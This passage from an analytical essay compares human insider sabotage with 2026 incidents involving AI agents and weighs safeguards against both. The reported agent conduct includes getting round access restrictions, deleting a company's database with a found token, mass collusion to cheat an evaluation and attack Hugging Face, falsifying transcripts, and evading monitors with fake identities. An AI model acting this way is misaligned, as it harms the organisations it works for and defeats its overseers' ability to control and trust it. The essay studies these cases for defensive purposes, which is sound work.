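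Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from tests and the company's own work. In some, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

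Searching for such actions afterwards takes a lot of work. In September, Anthropic separately reviewed four incidents in cybersecurity tests. It scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

### What a fixed script lacks

The published times are patchy, and the two coding accidents have the fewest.

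| | Preparation | Execution | First harmful act to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | not published | not published | not published |
| PocketOS | not published | 9 seconds | not published |
| Hugging Face | about 45 hours | 43 to 67 hours | at most 67 hours |
| UK test | not published | up to about 3½ days | up to about 3½ days |
| False police tip | not published | not published | more than two months |

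A script performs the steps its author wrote, so if its credentials fail, it normally stops with an error or goes on to the next line. The PocketOS agent instead found another token and used it. Yung-Hsun Lin's bomb at Medco failed because of a coding error and stayed broken for five months until he corrected it. An agent can read the error message, rewrite its code and try again in the same session.

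An agent can also react to what people do, whereas Roger Duronio's trigger at UBS PaineWebber could only check the time. When someone publicly challenged the code in the UK test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. Vitek Boden did something similar at Maroochy Shire when he changed his station number.

Many copies of a script can repeat the same action in many places at once, while many agents can also divide different kinds of work between them. One agent on the OpenAI message board handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point worked on something that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the others information. On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read Hugging Face's files, the proportion of agents taking part in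 the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A script mainly shortens the execution phase, but a group of agents can also shorten preparation, because hundreds of them can look for a way in at the same time.

Stopping one copy of an agent may not be enough either. In the UK test, an agent left public instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Whoever cleans up has to look for what the agent left behind, as they would after a logic bomb.

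Unlike a logic bomb, an AI agent can refuse to take part in an attack. At least one agent that came across the Hugging Face attack judged it malicious and declined to join. Hundreds of other agents were willing to continue, so its refusal made little difference.

Agents leave a much longer record than a logic bomb. Keith Jones could read Duronio's 25-line trigger in full. The agents on OpenAI's message board posted about ten messages and files a minute for five days, often in abbreviations that made little sense without context. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, and copies of that model had joined the attack. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified. The ones METR found were all small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

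### Where the agents were slow

The attack on Hugging Face took days, and the agents may not have needed it. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had a general way to cheat, which let them work out the flag for any task. But they expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag and spent the following days trying to get past it by deception, though OpenAI wasn't running such a check. According to METR, the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

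Working together also wasted some of their time. Their coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and some groups came into conflict over shared equipment. Several agents crashed their own machines during experiments. Others investigated whether Hugging Face's servers were connected to the test's target programs and found no evidence that they were.

Much of the waiting was for people to act. After finding the login details on 10 July, agents asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face. They received permission for a few, but other requests went unanswered. An agent found a way to read files without permission 19 hours after the agents found the login details. In the UK test, the agent could produce fake identities and messages quickly, but its plan depended on a maintainer accepting the code.

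Makwana prepared his attack on Fannie Mae in 97 minutes, while the agents at Hugging Face took about 45 hours. He already had root access to the servers, but the agents had to find a way in. The PocketOS agent found a token with permission to delete everything, and needed only one request to do it.

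## Whether automated execution is the real dividing line

The automation claim is that how long someone has to catch an attack depends on whether its execution is automated, not on whether a person or an AI system started it. The rival claim is that people act slowly enough for someone to catch them, while AI systems act too fast. The cases from Omega Engineering to Hugging Face allow a rough test of both.

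### Where the claims come from

Nobody seems to have explicitly published the automation claim about insiders, but two authors have made its main argument about other subjects. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre argues that the damage a failing system can do before a person corrects it depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system works and how long the correction takes. He counts anything that performs a task by itself once activated as autonomous, even a toaster. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) describes his image of a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the trigger is released. Scharre also applies the idea to Knight Capital, whose automated order router had no AI in it. In a passage that AI and Faith quotes, he says the firm's loss shows "the risk of using an autonomous system in a high-stakes application".

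The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, calls a system tightly coupled when its steps allow no delay, run in a fixed order and leave little slack. According to *Book Review*, a discussion of his theory, a system isn't tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking time. One of Perrow's examples is a dam, which is easy to understand but leaves no time to react once it breaks. He also stresses the value of a warning. In 1963 a landslide sent a wave over the Vaiont dam in Italy without any warning, and about 2,000 people died. When the Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976, people had a few hours of warning, and only a few died.

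Among published work, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) comes closest to the rival claim that human insiders are slow enough to catch. It makes a weaker claim, attributing the insider risk from AI agents to their autonomy and contrasting this with traditional insider threats, "which depend on human motivation and limited attention". *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), which deals with human attackers, comes close to denying the rival claim. It says that every extra minute of an insider attack means more data or systems lost, and that human review of every flagged event is too slow.

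### The main cases side by side

| Case | Preparation | Dormancy | Execution | First detection | What stopped or limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, 1996 | 99 days from first known test to last | 62 days after the last test | not measured | the crash | nothing; the backup tapes were gone |
| UBS, 2002 | months | at least 10 days | not measured | the crash | backups of 80% of servers |
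| Medco, 2003–05 | not known | 457 days until discovery | none | a colleague, 112 days before the trigger date | a coding error, then the discovery |
| Fannie Mae, 2008 | 97 minutes | 5 of 99 planned days | none | a colleague, 94 days before the trigger date | the discovery |
| Siemens, 2014–16 | not known | months at a time | small failures over two years | each failure at once, the cause after two years | the client got the password |
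| Eaton, 2019 | not known | not known | not published | crashes 36 days before the lockout | the lockout left files in place |
| NCS, 2023 | 71 days from the first unauthorised login | none | within two days | the next working day | nothing reported |
| Rhyne's employer, 2023 | 16 days | under 8 hours | not published | password notices as it began | a week's notice of the server shutdowns |
| Opexus, 2025 | none known | none | about 56 minutes | not public | not published |
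| Maroochy, 2000 | not known | none | up to 95 days | 57 days after the first faults | an arrest |
| Knight, 2012 | 5 days of installation | 9 years, by accident | 45 minutes | as the market opened | staff regained control |
| Atlassian, 2022 | review and tests | none | 23 minutes | a customer, after 8 minutes | backups |
| PocketOS, 2026 | not published | none | 9 seconds | not published | the hosting company helped recover the data |
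| Hugging Face, 2026 | about 45 hours | none | 43 to 67 hours | not published | most agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face cut off the rest |
| UK test, 2026 | not published | none | up to 3½ days | security monitoring on the last day | a maintainer rejected the code; staff stopped the runs |

### Phase by phase

The time window has three parts. Let $A$ be the time from the first noticeable sign to the first destructive command, $E$ the time from there to the last destructive command, and $U$ the time after that in which someone can still undo the harm. Then

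$$W = A + E + U.$$

Automation shortens $E$. It often lengthens $A$, because only code can lie dormant, and $U$ depends mostly on backups.

Taken literally, the automation claim is wrong. At UBS, the code was on the servers for at least ten days before it deleted anything. At Opexus, where Muneeb Akhter probably typed the commands himself, 62 minutes passed between his dismissal and the last deletion. Leaving backups aside, there was more than 200 times as long to stop the automated attack. A narrower version is more plausible: once the destruction has begun, the time left to save anything depends on whether execution is automated, not on who started it.

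Preparation times count against the rival claim, because Rajendrasinh Makwana at Fannie Mae and Muneeb at Opexus both prepared faster than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The two men already had the access they wanted, which probably explains more of the difference than whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. Dormancy doesn't support the rival claim either, because every attacker in the table who chose to wait was human.

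The automation claim should be strongest for execution, but there is less evidence for it than there appears to be. Only PocketOS, Atlassian, Knight and Opexus have published execution times in minutes or seconds, and none of them was a logic bomb.

A fair test would keep the task the same and change only the method. Opexus and Atlassian come fairly close, since both cases involved deleting a long list of customers' data, one item after another. Muneeb averaged 35 seconds per database. Atlassian's script averaged 1.6 seconds per site, 22 times as fast. At that pace, Muneeb would have finished in two and a half minutes.

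Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026) reports that the twins forgot to stop a video-call recording, which captured them. *Twin brothers deleted 96 government databases after being fired*, jnord's summary of the coverage, includes the line "You shoulda had a kill script." Sohaib was presumably talking to Muneeb, who was the one still connected. The remark suggests that Muneeb hadn't prepared a script, though he could still have pasted commands in batches.

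No pair of cases compares a person's script with an agent's script on the same job, but there is good reason to expect no difference, since a server takes as long to carry out a command whoever sent it. A support thread from Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, provides some evidence. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that a deletion requested through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the web dashboard. The thread doesn't identify who or what sent the request, but the time available to recover the volume would have been the same in any case.

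Railway's two routes also show why the word "automated" is flawed. The PocketOS loss was so fast because a single command, which a person could have typed, reached everything.

Code also makes it easy to attack when nobody is at work, which delays detection. Of the 29 attacks for which Flynn and colleagues knew the day of the week, none began on a Saturday. Makwana's script was due to run on a Saturday, Daniel Rhyne's tasks ran on one, and Kandula Nagaraju's deletions at NCS began on one. All three men used code, though three cases are very few.

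### Does slow preparation give people away?

A defender of the rival claim could reply that people need time to prepare and leave traces while they do. Coworkers can also notice a person more easily than a program. Collins and colleagues found that other employees were the most common source of detection in their programming cases, while system failures accounted for 20%.

Slow attackers still escape notice for a long time. In one of the same cases, three employees sabotaged their company's network for more than eight months and programmed its computers to erase the evidence. The company found out when the employees demanded more than $150,000 each to settle a discrimination claim. David Tinley kept up his scheme at Siemens for about two years. In both cases, the slow pace gave defenders time to find the sabotage but didn't prompt them to look for it.

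A person can also use AI to prepare faster. Rhyne spent days looking up ordinary Windows commands that an AI tool could now supply in one conversation or put into a finished script. If people give themselves away while preparing, such a tool removes much of the chance to catch them, even though a human is still the attacker. The Opexus case supports this only in part. Muneeb needed almost no preparation, but AI was not the reason, since his two known questions to the AI tool were about clearing logs.

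### Scripts that stop and agents that go on

A script can't adapt once it is running. Scharre says this is true of automation in general, which does exactly what its programmers told it to do even when the situation has changed. In a footnote, he acknowledges that a future general AI might adapt to new situations, and he cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the more serious dangers that could bring.

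AI agents already adapt to some extent, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. People adapt too, and Vitek Boden kept changing his station number at Maroochy. But Boden adapted at human speed, working from a car, while Roger Duronio's logic bomb at UBS ran at machine speed but couldn't adapt. An agent can adapt at machine speed, and the rival claim is right that this is new.

An agent's ability to adapt matters mainly before the destructive command. Errors and missing permissions stop many scripts by accident, but an agent can work around them, so a company that has unknowingly relied on them will be less safe when agents do the same work. Working around these obstacles can take an agent hours, as it did at Hugging Face. Once the agent has a working token and sends the request, its ability to adapt no longer affects how long the deletion takes.

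### Forty administrators or forty copies

Scharre gives another reason to treat machines differently. Different people in the same situation make different mistakes, but a flaw in one automated system is likely to be in every identical system. A whole fleet can therefore fail together, even if each machine is more reliable than a person.

Suppose that each of the roughly 40 people who shared the root password at UBS had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a saboteur in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them did would be about 1 in 250, and the chance that all 40 did would be practically zero. If they were instead 40 copies of an AI model, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model had a flaw that made every copy attack, an attack would be 40 times less likely in any given year. But if one happened, all 40 copies would take part, and no loyal copy would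 be left to notice.

Real copies fall between these extremes. In the UK test, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, so copies of the same model didn't all behave alike. On OpenAI's message board, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They influenced one another, so the calculation that assumes independence is unreliable here.

Running many copies of an agent helps less in executing an attack than in preparing it. Duronio was one person, and a plain script was enough to run his trigger on more than a thousand servers. A person who can afford to run a thousand agents also has the advantage in preparation, so it separates attackers with AI from attackers without it.

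### Grievances and fear

Human insiders usually have a motive, show signs of it, and have something to lose. An AI agent can't be passed over for a bonus or sent to prison.

There were warning signs, but employers seldom managed to act on them. Worrying behaviour preceded most of the attacks in the Secret Service study, but it is too common among loyal staff to identify a saboteur. Opexus had an explicit warning about the Akhters, which was much better evidence, and still left one account open.

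Agents can also give warning signs. At Hugging Face, the first came 15 days before any files were taken. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a harder case, the "agentic insider threat", in which an agent has learned a slightly wrong goal in training but behaves well whenever someone tests it. In one version, the agent acts on that goal only when a trigger occurs, and the logs contain nothing unusual until then.

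This resembles dormancy in a logic bomb, but there is no separate file for a colleague to find. An engineer who suspects a bomb can read the code or change the clock on a copy of the server. According to the survey, even the triggered action looks normal to anyone who doesn't already know the trigger, and no evaluation before release can detect such an agent. The second claim is true by the survey's own definition, so it proves little about real systems. The Hugging Face attack and the UK incident both came to light because agents misbehaved during tests.

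Fear of punishment is harder to weigh. It didn't stop the Akhters, who had already been to prison, but these cases include only people it failed to stop. It could have stopped a great many others. If so, sabotage by people is rare largely because they expect to be caught, and that protection is lost when an agent has the same access. This would affect how often attacks happen rather than how quickly they unfold, so it is compatible with the narrower automation claim, but it is also the best reason not to rely on that claim alone.

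### Counting the automated phases

Counting how many phases of an attack are automated might refine the distinction. Boden worked by hand throughout, and the engineers at Maroochy had weeks to respond. Duronio automated the installation, the waiting and the deletion, and UBS had minutes at best once the deletion began. An agent can also do the preparation, so on this view it should leave defenders the least time.

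Automated execution works as the dividing line for PocketOS but not for Hugging Face, where agents did the work in every phase and the attack took days. It also fails for Siemens, where both the waiting and the execution were automated, yet the company had about two years to have somebody else look at the code. At Eaton, Davis Lu's kill switch was automatic too, but the earlier crashes had given the company 36 days of warning.

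A better refinement is to ask what the attack still has to wait for. Tinley's code waited for dates, Lu's for a change to his account, and the Hugging Face agents for login details and for people to answer their requests. The PocketOS agent had nothing to wait for once it had the token. This is close to Perrow's idea of slack. A window is short when no remaining step needs a person, a date or a missing permission, and when one command, or many running at once, can reach everything of value. Automation removes the wait for a person to type, often the longest wait left. An agent may remove other waits, such as the one for someone to notice an error and fix the script.

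### Safeguards that work whoever acts

Scharre's safeguard is a person in the loop, who must approve each action before the machine continues. He assumes this person wants the machine to work as intended. In an insider attack, the person at the controls is the attacker, so someone else has to approve the actions.

| Safeguard | Depends on a human attacker? | Would probably have helped | Would have done little |
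|---|---|---|---|
| A second person approves destructive commands | no | Fannie Mae, Knight, Opexus, PocketOS | Siemens, Atlassian |
| A limit on how much one change can reach | no | Cisco, NCS, Opexus, Atlassian | PocketOS |
| Delayed deletion | no | Cisco, NCS, Opexus, Atlassian, PocketOS | Knight, Maroochy |
| Offline backups | no | Omega, UBS, PocketOS | Knight, Maroochy, Eaton's lockout |
| Watching for grievances | yes | perhaps Omega | Knight, Atlassian, all the AI agents |
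| Closing access at dismissal | mostly | Fannie Mae, Shionogi, Cisco, NCS, Opexus | Omega, UBS, Eaton |
| Fear of punishment | yes | no way to tell | Knight, Atlassian, all the AI agents |

Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person sees the details that could cause harm. Atlassian's reviewers didn't check the list of identifiers. At UBS, Duronio might have used the shared root password to approve his own request.

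Whether limiting deletions would prevent this kind of damage depends on how a company stores its data. If Opexus had allowed each account ten deletions a day, 86 of the 96 databases would have survived. At UBS the limit would have had to apply to installing the bomb, because each copy wiped only the server it was on. A limit would not have helped PocketOS, where a single deletion destroyed both the live data and the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that both were on the same volume and that Railway asked for no confirmation.

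Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons to make a similar point about reach. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, while a Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours. The same targeting error is therefore more dangerous in a Harpy, because the drone has more time and a wider area to find a wrong target.

Delayed deletion adds directly to $U$. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that most of the company's pages and tools for human users made destructive actions hard to do by accident and easy to undo, but that agents tend to use the programming interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. The attack took nine seconds, so the delay multiplies the time available by about 19,000.

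Even so, a 48-hour delay can run out over a weekend. A volume deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday is gone for good at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before the staff return. Customers would probably complain much sooner if it held a live database, but perhaps not if it held an archive. Atlassian's 14 days are safer. The account that requests the deletion must also be unable to shorten the delay, or a saboteur will do that first.

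Some harmful actions can't be held for approval or undone. Knight's trades were final within moments, and spilled sewage can't be returned to the pipe. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre points out that people can't intervene within milliseconds in stock trading. Regulators have therefore installed circuit breakers, which automatically take a stock offline if its price moves too quickly (Foreign Policy, 2018). A company could similarly freeze any account that makes too many deletions in a minute. It could do this before anyone understood the cause, which often takes longer to find. In Scharre's account of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, automatic safety systems reacted within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open.

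*Rising From the Ashes* proposes AI agents that learn how each user normally behaves and explain why an event looks suspicious. These agents could detect attackers of either kind sooner. At Opexus, automated detection would have been enough, because a person who saw the first alert would have had time to save most of the databases. At PocketOS, the response would also have had to be automatic and finish within nine seconds.

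### Safeguards that need a person on the other side

Watching for grievances might have led Omega to check its server, since managers knew that Timothy Lloyd was hostile and that only he controlled the server. At UBS, Duronio's anger was obvious on the day he left, but only a search of the servers would have revealed the bomb. Flynn and colleagues suggest that telling employees about extra monitoring around departures might deter sabotage. Neither measure helps against a mistake like Atlassian's or an agent trying to finish its task.

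Closing access is a mixed case because the dismissal that prompts it happens only to people, but a closed account keeps out anyone who tries to use it. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a key that works only for one task and expires when that task ends. At PocketOS, a token limited to the test environment would have protected the production data. Flynn and colleagues propose blocking remote logins from computers that don't belong to the account's owner, which can work in the same way. The check is fully automatic and doesn't depend on the attacker's motives, although they warn that an intruder can fake a computer's address.
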